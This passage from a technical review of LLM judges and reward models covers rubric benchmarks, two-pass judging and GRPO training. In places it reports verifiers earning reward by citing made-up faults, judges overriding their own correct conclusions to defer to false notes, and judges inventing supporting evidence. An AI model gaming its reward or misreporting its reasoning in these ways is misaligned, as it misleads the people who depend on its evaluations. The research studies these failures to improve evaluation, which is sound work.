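The benchmark's pairs come from existing preference data, including RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer3, a large collection of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues kept three kinds of pairs. In the first, the prompt combined several requirements, some of them perhaps unstated. In the second, the rejected response looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more elaborately formatted or more confident in tone. The third kind came from reasoning problems on which judge models made two or more distinct errors in their written assessments. About 36% of the final pairs are chat, about 24% are code problems and about 24% are science problems.

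Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only what both supported, usually four to six criteria. Some cover things the user never mentioned, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

Each judge decided the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and with the human rubric.

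| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the other judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5. Switching from these rubrics to the human one added another 22 to 28 points for every judge. Zhang and colleagues attribute this second gain to the criteria, since the judge and the checking procedure stayed the same.

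The difference was largest on safety, where methods with generated criteria scored 25 to 39% and those with human criteria scored 89 to 95%. In one case, the user asked for a lurid description of a real celebrity's body. The generated criteria checked for the requested details, and none required a refusal.

Using more computation to generate rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many it sampled. Repeatedly refining a rubric moved Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% when given just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

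Later, more elaborate methods ran into the same limit. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per prompt, fill the gaps in the best one and delete criteria that favoured a weak model's answers. The resulting rubrics picked the right response in 59.8% of RubricBench pairs, even though the paper counted only pairs with clearly different scores. An agent with no set procedure for building rubrics reached 59.3%.

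### BR-RM's score, and why it is below 50%

Zhang and colleagues also tested two judges that normally choose their own criteria. BR-RM-14B scored 46.3% overall and 50.0% on code, and RM-R1-32B scored 44.6% and 49.5%. The overall difference is about 20 pairs, too few to rank the two judges. Both did best on safety, at 58.8% for BR-RM and 60.0% for RM-R1, and BR-RM did worst on chat, at 40.1%.

A score below 50% is possible because the benchmark over-represents pairs in which the worse response looks better. Suppose a judge spots the real difference in 30% of pairs and otherwise picks the more polished response, which is wrong in 80% of the remaining pairs. Its accuracy is then $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 44\%$. This is worse than chance, although the judge would probably beat chance on ordinary pairs. BR-RM can therefore score 92.1% on RewardBench and 46.3% here, and neither score is an estimate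 of its accuracy on a typical request.

The result still counts against the idea that choosing a few criteria first keeps style from deciding the verdict, because these pairs test exactly that. Zhang and colleagues did not give BR-RM the human criteria, so the result does not show whether it chose criteria badly, checked the responses badly, or both. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same pairs, and it scored higher than BR-RM, at 61.0%, without choosing criteria or generating any text.

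### Missed criteria and "hallucinated" ones

To see what was wrong with the generated rubrics, Zhang and colleagues matched them against the human ones. Suppose the human rubric has $M$ criteria, of which $H$ match at least one generated criterion. The generated rubric has $K$ criteria, and $u_k$ is 1 if the $k$-th matches no human criterion and 0 if it does. Then

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{H}{M}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

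The savings question from the previous section, which left out the interest rate, is also in RubricBench. Its human rubric has three criteria: the response notices that information is missing, avoids calculating from guessed figures, and asks the user for what it needs. Suppose a judge writes five criteria: the response asks for the rate, calculates correctly, shows the formula, states a final amount, and uses clear language. Only the first matches a human criterion, so recall is 1/3 and the hallucination rate is 4/5.

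Across five methods of generating rubrics, recall of the human criteria ranged from 26% to 54%, and the hallucination rate ranged from 54% to 76%. CheckEval, which starts from broad criteria that people have selected, had the highest recall. OpenRubric wrote the most criteria, 15.4 per prompt, but still missed more than half of the human ones.

"Hallucination" is a misleading name for the second measure. In the savings example, checking the arithmetic is sensible, even though the experts did not list it. The matching rule is also strict, since two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Long lists almost inevitably score badly. If a list of 15 criteria matched each of five human criteria exactly once, the other ten would count as hallucinations, a rate of 67%.

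Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, which gave a much lower estimate of how many criteria are invented. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. Most of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable, and the low recall is the more serious problem.

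### Java code for every SQL query

One user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries and wanted it "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge this, define which queries it would support, and write code for those.

The generated rubric did not capture the user's problem. It required specific tools, such as the library JSqlParser, and a specific programming pattern, though the user had mentioned neither. It also treated "all the cases" as a literal requirement. Response A was a partial converter that claimed to handle everything. Response B explained that full coverage was not feasible and offered a limited version. The experts preferred B, but the judge chose A because B failed the completeness criterion. Rereading the responses more carefully under the same criteria would have confirmed the mistake.

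Elsewhere in their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe two responses to the same request. A does not compile, while B compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. Zhang and colleagues count a judge's choice of B there as an error. If these are the same two responses as in the example, B was honest about its limits but hardly useful, and it is unclear which response was better.

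### Errors that good criteria don't prevent

Even with human rubrics, the judges got at least 15% of the pairs wrong. To separate the effect of the rubrics from the skill of the judge, Zhang and colleagues had two people label 100 random pairs. With human rubrics, the people were right 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With Gemini's own rubrics, the figures fell to 61% and 54%. Poor rubrics lowered people's accuracy about as much as Gemini's, but Gemini also made more mistakes than people did with good rubrics.

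In one case, the user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that Response B failed this requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the judge counted how many criteria each response met and picked the one that met four out of five, although the criterion it failed was essential. Sometimes both responses met every criterion, and the judge had to decide based on something outside the rubric.

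### Testing the human standard

The human rubrics may have had an unfair advantage. The annotators did not see the responses, but Zhang and colleagues later tested rubrics on other model responses to check that the criteria separated good from bad. If they revised any rubrics after this check, those rubrics contain information that the judges never had. The annotators may also have known that they were writing for a benchmark full of traps, whereas the judges were instructed to write an ordinary checklist.

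The criterion against calculating from guessed figures describes what the losing response to the savings question did. The judge may have anticipated this mistake, since ReVeR's generator predicted it from the prompt alone. The comparison would be fairer if the judge were warned, before writing its rubric, that the better-looking response may be the worse one.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, warn that the wording of a criterion can reveal the verdict. They trained a small classifier on the text of criteria from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, without showing it any responses. It predicted with 80 to 88% balanced accuracy whether a judge would pass or fail a response. Always guessing the more common verdict would score 50%. Judges more often failed responses on criteria containing words such as "fail".

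Some of this is legitimate, because most responses really do fail a demanding criterion. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases. When they reversed the criterion and kept the response, the verdict changed as it should in 17 to 32% of cases. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, so stronger judges may do much better.

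This finding doesn't explain the gap on RubricBench. The judge applies the same criteria to both responses in a pair, so wording alone cannot determine which one should win. The finding is a bigger problem for pointwise judges, whose scores may partly reflect the rubric's wording.

Human rubrics can also be wrong. In *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), three in-house analysts compared expert and generated rubrics blind for 45 financial research questions, and each significantly preferred the generated ones. Some of the expert rubrics contained confirmed errors, and others listed facts the question had not asked for. The generated rubrics came from an elaborate system that follows expert guidance and researches every expected figure, so they are not typical of what a judge writes on the spot.

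Lee and colleagues also found that coverage of the experts' criteria poorly predicts agreement with their rankings of responses. Qworld, a simpler generator, covered more of the expert criteria than FinAutoRubric when they compared only the topics and ignored the expected figures, but it agreed least with the experts' rankings on all three benchmarks. A criterion such as "states the company's debt ratio" is little use to a judge that doesn't have the correct ratio.

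Sun and colleagues retested judges on RubricBench and again found a gap between generated and human rubrics, but they found no average benefit from self-written rubrics over using none. GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones, close to the 56.4% and 84.7% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. Across five judges, the average score was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with a self-written one. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric in the retest, compared with 40.2% in the original, although the two teams published nearly identical prompts.

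### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues argue that judges write poor rubrics because they describe what a good response looks like, when they need criteria that separate two close candidates. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), learns such criteria from 36,591 labelled pairs in HelpSteer3. A language model reads each pair and proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better than the other one. These go into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new prompt, a small network picks six of them without seeing the responses, and the judge compares the responses on each:

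$$F(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to prompt $x$, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's finding. $z_i$ starts at 1 if only $y_1$ passes the criterion, at −1 if only $y_2$ passes, and at 0 otherwise. The judge then adds 0.25 if $y_1$ is better on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if $y_2$ is better. If the total is positive, $y_1$ wins. For example, suppose two criteria have combined weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If only $y_1$ passes the first and is better on it, and both pass the second but $y_2$ is slightly better, the total is $0.6 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.70$.

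After each round of training, SVR finds pairs in which the preferred response has a total of 0.2 or less. It derives new criteria from these hard pairs and from responses that a language model writes to look good but contain flaws. The name comes from the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on RubricBench, 0.3 points below the human rubrics. But SVR and the human rubrics gave different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those.

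SVR probably has not learned to identify what matters in each task. It scored 81.5% with a single criterion per prompt. Sun and colleagues counted 45,693 criterion selections on RubricBench, and only 34 were of criteria specific to code or science. Yet nearly half the pairs come from those fields, and SVR scored above 82% on both. General criteria, such as sticking to what the user requested, must have decided most of those cases. Such criteria have an advantage on a benchmark where the losing response is often the longer one.

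HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the test sets, but this does not remove the labellers' habits from the data. SVR averaged 87.2% on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, compared with 87.0% for the same judge with no rubric and 78.5% with self-written rubrics.

The weights given to the criteria seem to matter more than the wording. When Sun and colleagues weighted the selected criteria equally, accuracy on RubricBench fell to 64.3%. Accuracy fell only to 73.5% when they instead built the bank of criteria by asking what makes a good response. Judges that write their own rubrics may therefore identify many of the right criteria but not which one should determine the verdict.

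### Borrowing human rubrics

A judge can use rubrics that experts have written for similar questions as examples. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, retrieved the rubrics of the 20 most similar HealthBench questions and gave them to Qwen3-14B before it wrote a new one. The model then missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of its own criteria matched none of theirs, also down from 56%. However, the new rubrics were more repetitive, often rewarding a response for urging a transfer to hospital and also penalising it for failing to.

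Dhole and Agichtein then scored responses with both generated rubrics and physicians' rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model wrote rubrics without examples and 0.55 when it was given retrieved examples. Training the model with reinforcement learning to imitate the physicians' rubrics brought its wording closer to theirs but lowered the correlation to 0.33.

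### Tracing errors to single checks

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied checklists that a response passes only if it passes every check. The main test used reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems, with planted flaws so that the correct reports were known. Hand-written checklists passed 96 to 98% of the correct reports, while model-generated ones passed 2 to 8%. Switching the judge among three Claude models changed the results by only a few points. Nearly every generated check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as advice on how to fix the weakness.

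To find the checks responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. For this kind of checklist, it has a simple form. If $F_i$ is the set of checks that report $i$ fails, each check in $F_i$ receives a share of

$$\phi = \frac{1}{|F_i|}$$

and every other check receives nothing. The share counts as credit if the report really was flawed and as blame if it was correct. Suppose one flawed report fails only check A, another fails A and B, and a third fails B, C and D, while a correct report fails D. Check A earns 1.5 in credit, and it must stay because nothing else catches the first report. Check D earns a third of a point in credit and a full point of blame. Deleting it loses no catch, since B and C still fail the third report, and it lets the correct report pass.

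Most of the judges in this report combine criteria less strictly than a checklist that requires every check to pass. This matters because allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed under a generated checklist from 5.6% to 69.4%. In a pairwise comparison, an unnecessary criterion does harm only if it favours the wrong response.

Asking a model to review the checklist made the checklist worse. After four rounds of revision by Claude Opus, a hand-written checklist that had passed 97% of correct reports passed 6% in one run and 11% in another. Across all the revision experiments on these reports, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had caused a correct report to fail. Revising with labelled examples worked much better. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports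 passing the generated checklist from 5.6% to more than 80%, and the checklist still caught everything it had caught before.

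## Re-assessing the responses in the light of the issues found

In turn 1, BR-RM chooses one to three criteria and lists suspected faults in each response, but does not pick a winner. In turn 2, the same model re-evaluates the two responses with those notes in its input and picks the better one. The notes may include faults that are not real and will sometimes omit the fault that matters, so the value of turn 2 depends on how the model uses them.

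### What turn 2 reads and writes

Jiao and colleagues describe turn 2 with a formula that, in simpler notation, is

$$t_2 \sim J(x, y_1, y_2, t_1)$$

The judge $J$, the prompt $x$ and the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the same as in the formula for turn 1. Here $t_1$ is the judge's full output from turn 1, and $t_2$ is its second assessment, which ends with the verdict. The re-evaluation is conditioned on the criteria and issues from turn 1, which are part of its input. The input also includes the full responses, so in turn 2 the judge can find faults that it missed in turn 1.

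The turn 2 prompt refers to a detailed quality analysis "from a previous evaluation" but doesn't mention that the judge wrote it. The judge must then fill in three labelled blocks: an analysis of Response 1, an analysis of Response 2, and a boxed 1 or 2 to name the winner. It cannot declare a tie or give a score.

Jiao and colleagues describe turn 2 as a targeted reread that tests the suspicions from turn 1, for example by verifying facts or checking weak reasoning. But in both analysis blocks, their printed prompt only instructs the judge to apply a suitable order of priorities to the "quality analysis findings", without telling it to check whether they are true. The judge may still check them, but that behavior would have to come from the model and its training, where a judge that accepts false findings will often pick the wrong response and lose reward.

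### Three orders of priority

The judge decides which of three orders fits the task.

| Kind of task | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy-critical, such as a factual or technical question | Correctness | Process | Presentation |
| Creative, such as a story or an open discussion | What the user intended | Quality of the content | Creativity |
| Instruction-following, where the user sets constraints | Adherence to the instructions | Content | Clarity |

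The orders have no weights. In ReVeR's scoring formula, good style cannot make up for a broken hard rule, whereas BR-RM's judge can follow its order strictly or loosely.

None of the three orders includes safety, although turn 1 has a criterion for it. If a user asks for something dangerous, a literal reading of "user intent" and "adherence" favours the response that complies. The 14-billion-parameter BR-RM still scores 93.7% on RM-Bench's safety prompts, so it has evidently learned to handle these cases from its training data or from the findings of turn 1.

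### One question, three flags

A hypothetical example shows what can happen to a flagged issue. A user asks when people first landed on the Moon and how long they walked on it, and wants the answer in one sentence. Response 1 answers in two sentences, giving 20 July 1969 and about two and a half hours. Response 2 answers in one sentence, giving July 1969 and about 21 hours. Suppose the reward model chooses Information Accuracy and Instruction Adherence as its criteria in turn 1 and flags three issues.

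| Issue flagged in turn 1 | What the judge finds in turn 2 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response 1: the date should be 21 July | The lander touched down on 20 July. Armstrong stepped out on 21 July, Universal Time, but the user asked about the landing. | Dismissed |
| Response 1: two sentences instead of one | True, but both facts are right. | Confirmed, then outweighed |
| Response 2: 21 hours is too long | The astronauts stayed for over 21 hours, but most of that time was inside the lander. | Confirmed, and decides the case |

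Response 1 wins if the judge treats the question as accuracy-critical. But the user also set a constraint, and the instruction-following order puts adherence before content. A judge that chose that order could make the same three findings and prefer Response 2, even though its answer is wrong.

The result could also have been wrong if turn 1 had missed the 21 hours. Turn 2 would then have started with no faults listed for Response 2, and with one real fault and one false one listed for Response 1.

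### What checking the flags can fix

The effect of a second check is easy to calculate if the judge looks only at the issues it has already flagged. Suppose that turn 1 flags a real flaw with probability $r$ and raises a false flag on a sound response with probability $f$. In turn 2, the judge keeps a real flag with probability $c$ and drops a false one with probability $d$. Then

$$P(\text{real flaw survives}) = rc, \qquad P(\text{false flag survives}) = f(1-d)$$

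The table applies these formulas to 100 responses with one real flaw each and 100 sound responses. The rates are invented for illustration, not measured on BR-RM.

| Second check | $r$ | $f$ | $c$ | $d$ | Real flaws kept | False flags kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | – | – | 70 | 20 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 63 | 4 |
| Perfect | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
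| Deferential | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 69 | 18 |
| Careful, after freer flagging | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 81 | 10 |

The careful check removes 16 false flags but also seven real ones. This reduces errors overall when flawed and sound responses are equally common, but if flawed ones were three times as common, the check would remove more real flags than false ones. Even the perfect check leaves 30 flaws undetected, because turn 1 never flagged them. If the second check is good, a developer may get better results by setting turn 1 to flag more possible flaws.

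BR-RM is not strictly bound by this limit, since it can reread the responses in full. Suppose it also finds 20% of the flaws that turn 1 missed, but wrongly flags 5% of the sound responses that turn 1 did not flag. The careful check then ends with 69 real flaws instead of 63 and eight false flags instead of four. None of these rates can be inferred from BR-RM's accuracy on the final verdict. To measure $d$, a developer would have to use false flags from turn 1, which are probably harder to dismiss than random false claims because the same model has already classified them as flaws.

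### A finder and a checker for proofs

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical proofs that works much like this calculation. Its proposer looks for possible errors in the whole proof, then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. Its validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error, and labels the error as not real, minor or substantial. These labels correspond to the judge dismissing a flag, finding it outweighed or confirming it as decisive.

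Nie and colleagues found that checking a proposed error was much easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model, gpt-oss-120b, had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The two figures come from different sets of items, so comparing complete systems is more useful. With the threshold set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the invalid ones, while taking 16 votes on each whole proof rejected 35.9%. OSVerify also did better when both methods had the same token budget.

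The validator was also limited by errors the proposer did not flag. On Hard2Verify, a set of proofs with expert annotations, the validator was already catching nearly everything the proposer found. Further training did not help, and the share of invalid proofs the validator rejected fell from 84.7% to 83.2%. On Putnam competition problems, where the proposer left more room for improvement, the same training raised that share from 70.4% to 89.6%.

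OSVerify rejects a proof if a single proposed error survives validation, so one false flag can cause it to reject a sound proof. If a sound proof attracts ten false flags and the validator independently drops each with 95% probability, at least one survives 40% of the time. OSVerify therefore samples the validator 16 times per error and sets a threshold on the share of votes. BR-RM is less vulnerable because it compares two responses, and false flags on each can partly cancel out. But it searches less thoroughly, since it lists the faults of both responses in one generation and deals with all of them in the next.

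### ReflectRM judges the analyses instead

A second pass can also examine the judge's own reasoning. In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and the Chinese internet company Baidu trained a judge that first compares two responses and then compares its own analyses of them.

ReflectRM begins with eight rollouts, which are independent attempts at the same comparison. Each produces an analysis and a verdict. It then picks the attempt in which the model was most confident, using only the 10% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. If $T_i$ is that set of tokens in attempt $i$, the confidence score is

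$$\text{Conf}_i = \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i} \log P(t)$$

The attempt with the highest score becomes the anchor. For example, an attempt that scores −1.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% for those tokens, ranks above one that scores −2.3, which corresponds to about 10%.

In the second stage, the judge compares each of the other seven analyses with the anchor's, in random order and with the prompt and both responses in view. It picks the analysis that is more insightful, accurate, fair and well reasoned. Only the attempts whose analyses beat the anchor's vote on the final verdict. The anchor joins the vote if no analysis beats its own or if the vote is tied.

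This procedure can overturn a majority. Suppose six of the eight attempts, including the anchor, favour Response 1 and two favour Response 2. If both attempts favouring Response 2 beat the anchor and only one of the other five does, Response 2 wins by two votes to one. But if all eight attempts favour the same response, the second stage cannot change the verdict. BR-RM does not have this restriction, because it writes a new verdict in turn 2.

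In one published ReflectRM case, a user asked the assistant to keep its replies succinct. Both responses agreed in a sentence, and Response 2 added a question offering help. The anchor analysis preferred Response 1 because the question was unnecessary. Another analysis favored Response 2 because the question showed engagement, and the second stage preferred that analysis, which matched the human label. The anchor analysis contained no factual mistake for the second stage to find. ReflectRM gave the user's instruction less weight and the conversation more, much as BR-RM might by ordering its priorities differently.

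### How much the second stage adds

Qin and colleagues trained the smaller version of ReflectRM on 13,692 ordinary preference pairs and 3,420 pairs of analyses, in which the analysis with the right verdict counted as better. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE-Preference, which contains human preferences from real conversations.

| Judge | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
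| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Trained on preference pairs only | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Trained on both kinds of pair, one pass | 75.2 | 76.6 |
| Trained on both kinds of pair, two stages | 76.4 | 77.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training on both kinds of pair adds 2.5 points before the judge uses the second stage, which adds another 1.2. For the larger model, training adds 1.5 points and the second stage adds 0.7.

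Some of the second-stage gain comes from sampling several attempts and voting. On RewardBench and RMB, the trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 80.3% in a single pass and 81.9% with the full procedure. When Qin and colleagues chose the same number of voters at random, it scored 80.9%, so comparing the analyses accounts for about one point of the 1.6-point gain. The anchor's verdict alone scored 77.8%, less than a single pass, so confidence was a poor guide to which attempt was right.

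The full procedure takes 15 generations: eight attempts and seven comparisons. Qin and colleagues compared it with 15 votes from a judge trained only on preference pairs. ReflectRM averaged 76.4% on the four benchmarks, and the judge averaged 73.6%. This choice of baseline favours ReflectRM, whose training alone brought it to 75.2% in one pass. Taking the 15 votes from a model with the same training would have isolated the benefit of the second stage.

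The gains were larger when a judge had to pick the right response in both orders. Across five benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 54.3% to 64.5%. Training accounted for 7.4 of the 10.2 points.

### When the judge defers to earlier notes

A second pass adds little if the judge defers to the first. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this kind of deference in judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, always the opposite of the judge's own. Given this false claim, a judge reversed up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved to their new location but still failed the work.

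In 67 to 75% of these harmful reversals by the two Claude models tested, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the note. The smaller judges more often invented evidence for the note or stopped looking once they found something that seemed to support it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely to report a type of error when the note was worded as an assertion that the error was present than when it was worded as a request to check. This matters for BR-RM because it receives its notes in turn 2 as a list of "Critical Issues". In the Moon example, "21 hours is too long" is an assertion, while "does 21 hours include time inside the lander?" would be a request to check. False claims of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did on four of the five datasets, and BR-RM's notes list only faults.

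These results probably overstate the danger for BR-RM. Brown and colleagues made every note contradict the judge, whereas many of BR-RM's notes are presumably true. The notes influenced the judges less when they came from another language model than when they came from an expert, though the effect was still substantial. BR-RM also loses reward in training when a false note leads it to the wrong verdict, and the judges in this experiment had no such training.

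An earlier verdict can have the same effect without any claim of expertise. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recheck messages that another model had classified for compliance with a company's rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the wrong labels when it couldn't see them and 11.3% when they were in the prompt. In a second set of messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label changed 10.2% of the judgments it had got right without one. The effect on numerical scores was weakest for code review, where an earlier low score reduced the new one by about 0.05 points out of 5, compared with about 0.3 for the other tasks.

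### Telling the judge to doubt the notes

Brown and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a one-line warning to the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the note also corrected only 12% of the judge's wrong verdicts, down from 30%. If the note always disagrees with the judge, then by these figures the warning improves accuracy when the judge alone is right more than about 58% of the time. The case for the warning would be weaker if the notes were usually true.

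A second audit was less effective than the one-line warning. The judge reviewed its own "fail" verdicts without tools and overturned any that did not cite a specific observed failure. Harmful reversals fell only from 18% to 16%, perhaps because a judge that has accepted a false note can usually cite something to support it.

Kapetanovic and colleagues got mixed results from similar instructions. When they added a warning to disregard earlier metadata, the share of correct judgments on the compliance messages that changed to the wrong label fell from 10.2% to 4.3%. The warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, and telling the model to reason step by step increased the drop in score from 0.43 to 0.63 points. More reasoning therefore does not reliably remove the influence of an earlier verdict.

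*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when judges used a supplied record to help decide whether documents were up to date. Gaps in the record made them miss problems. After a warning that the record might be incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 went back to the documents and caught most or all of those problems, but they also raised false alarms about as often as they had without the record. Although the experiment used only 24 pairs of documents, the results suggest that the judges went from relying on the record to ignoring it, when it would have been better to check each entry.

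### Faults that are not there

A judge that looks again may also find problems that do not exist. Jiao and colleagues suggest that BR-RM's accuracy falls after more than two turns because it starts "hallucinating subtle errors", but they did not count the invented errors. In *ReflectRM*, the judge critiqued and revised its first verdict in a plain second pass and averaged 78.0% on RewardBench and RMB, compared with 80.3% for the trained model in one pass. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) also had models review their own judgments, and nearly every combination of model and prompt got worse. The decline was small for the stronger models. GPT-4o, for example, lost 0.01 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms.

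Invented faults can go unnoticed because they do not always change the verdict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the issues in a proof and score it. They noted that the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score for made-up reasons. BR-RM's outcome reward has the same weakness, since the judge can pick the better response while citing a fault that the other response does not have.

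As a remedy, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score. Using its ratings in training raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier also measured this quality, part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to get high ratings rather than to write better analyses. Like Nie and colleagues, Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one. They then labelled new proofs by sampling many analyses and keeping the issues that a majority of checks confirmed.

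Majorities offer less protection when the checkers share a misconception. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to attack the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that did not exist. A single empirical test refuted the claim. BR-RM cannot run such a test because it only reads and writes text in both turns. Jiao and colleagues list code runners and document retrieval among possible extensions.

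## Training the judge on its verdicts and on its reasons

BR-RM's reward for both turns depends only on whether its final pick is the response labelled better, not on whether it chose sensible criteria or listed real issues. Four papers from 2026 argue that verdicts alone are too weak a signal because a judge can pick the right response for bad reasons, so they also reward the reasons.

### From verdicts to updates

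Jiao and colleagues trained Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on a mix of four sets of preference pairs. HelpSteer3 covers general requests in several languages. A set of about 80,000 pairs from Skywork emphasises instruction-following, reasoning and safety. Of the two smaller sets, one contains about 8,000 pairs of programming answers and the other about 10,000 pairs of maths solutions.

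Training ran for 400 steps. At each step the judge wrote eight complete two-turn traces for each of 128 pairs, for a total of 51,200 comparisons and about 410,000 traces. The Skywork, code and maths sets alone hold about 98,000 pairs, so the judge saw at most about half of the mixture.

Each trace earns a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{correct format, right verdict} \\ -10 & \text{correct format, wrong verdict} \\ -100 & \text{broken format} \end{cases}$$

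GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, turns these rewards into changes to the model. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. The advantage of trace $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of eight. The update makes every token of a trace more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two limits keep the changes small. The update stops pushing once a trace has become 28% more likely, or 20% less likely, than it was under an earlier version of the model. A small penalty also discourages the judge from drifting far from the original Qwen3.

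Suppose five of the eight traces reach the right verdict and three the wrong one. The mean reward is −3.75 and the standard deviation is 4.84, so each right trace has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong trace has one of −1.29. If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. In a group with no format errors, the size of the penalty for a wrong verdict doesn't matter, because a penalty of −1 would give the same advantages.

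It does matter when a trace breaks the format. With five right traces, two wrong ones and one malformed one, the mean falls to −15 and the standard deviation rises to 32.4. The advantages are then +0.46 for a right verdict, +0.15 for a wrong one and −2.62 for the malformed trace, so the update makes the two wrong traces slightly more likely. This happens whenever a group contains a malformed trace, because a single one pulls the mean down to −12.5 or lower, below the −10 for a wrong verdict. In this group, a format penalty milder than −60 would have prevented this. Jiao and colleagues made the penalty heavy so that the judge would learn the format first, and the side effect should fade as malformed traces become rare.

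### Credit for turn 1

Turn 1 contains no verdict, so its reward must come from somewhere else. According to the paper's text, both turns receive the same reward, and each counts as a separate training example. The paper's pseudocode instead labels the turn 1 reward as a format reward and uses the verdict only to reward turn 2.

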